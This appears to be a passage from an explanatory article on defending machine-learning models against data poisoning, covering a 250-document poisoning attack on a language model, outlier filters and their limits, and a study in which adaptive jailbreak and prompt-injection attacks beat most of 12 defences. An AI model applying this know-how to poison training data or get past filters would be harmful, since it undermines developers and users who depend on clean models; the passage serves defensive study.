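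Newer defences for language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompts that make a model break its rules and against malicious instructions hidden in the text it reads. Some of these defences used a separate detector to screen the input. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations.

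### Filtering text for a language model

The 250-document attack is a useful test case because the poisoned share is so small. If staff built the clean sample by reading 10,000 of the largest model's roughly 260 million training documents, chosen at random, there would be only about a 1% chance that any of them was poisoned. The chance would be far higher if 5% of the dataset were poisoned.

The filter would learn from the sample that ordinary documents don't end in several hundred random tokens. If it discarded the strangest 5%, or 13 million documents, it would very probably remove the poison. Nearly every discarded document would be harmless, but false alarms matter much less here than in a weather service, because nobody has to investigate them and the developer just trains on slightly less text.

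But discarding the strangest 5% would also remove unusual material the model needs, such as text in rare languages. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many patterns important for a model's accuracy occur in only a few training examples. Using a separate trusted sample for each language would reduce this loss, though each sample would need enough documents to show what is normal.

A trusted sample helps much less if the poison is fluent text, which may not be measurably far from the average. RONI is also impractical here because it would require retraining a large model 260 million times.

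### What filters cost the attacker

A filter can still be worth using, even though adaptive attacks show that filters can fail. In the example with 1,000 items, an attacker could move the average by 0.09 units without a filter by placing one item 90 units away. With the filter, the same shift takes 30 items. Koh and colleagues call the distance filter essential because, without a limit on distance, an attacker can change the model as much as they like.

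Filters also stop attackers who don't plan for them. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past their five filters. The researchers' own attacks used more information than many real attackers would have, including the clean training data, the test data and the exact training method. When the defender trained the model slightly differently from what the attacker expected, the filter that discards items the model fits poorly greatly reduced the damage, but the other four filters did not.

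How much a filter protects depends on the data. On MNIST-1-7, the distance and slab filters kept the damage from 3% poisoned data close to zero. Without the slab filter, an attack with 1% poisoned data raised the error from 0.7% to 4%. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest calculating the worst error an attack could cause on known clean datasets similar to the one a developer plans to use. This would show in advance whether a filter is likely to work as well as it did on MNIST-1-7 or fail as it did on the film reviews.

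The limit on each item's influence is most useful against attackers who want to make the whole model worse, because they need to change many of its answers. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 50 poisoned items were enough to make a model misclassify one chosen image. A spammer who wants to get one message through may need only a few items that look almost normal, in which case the limit hardly matters.
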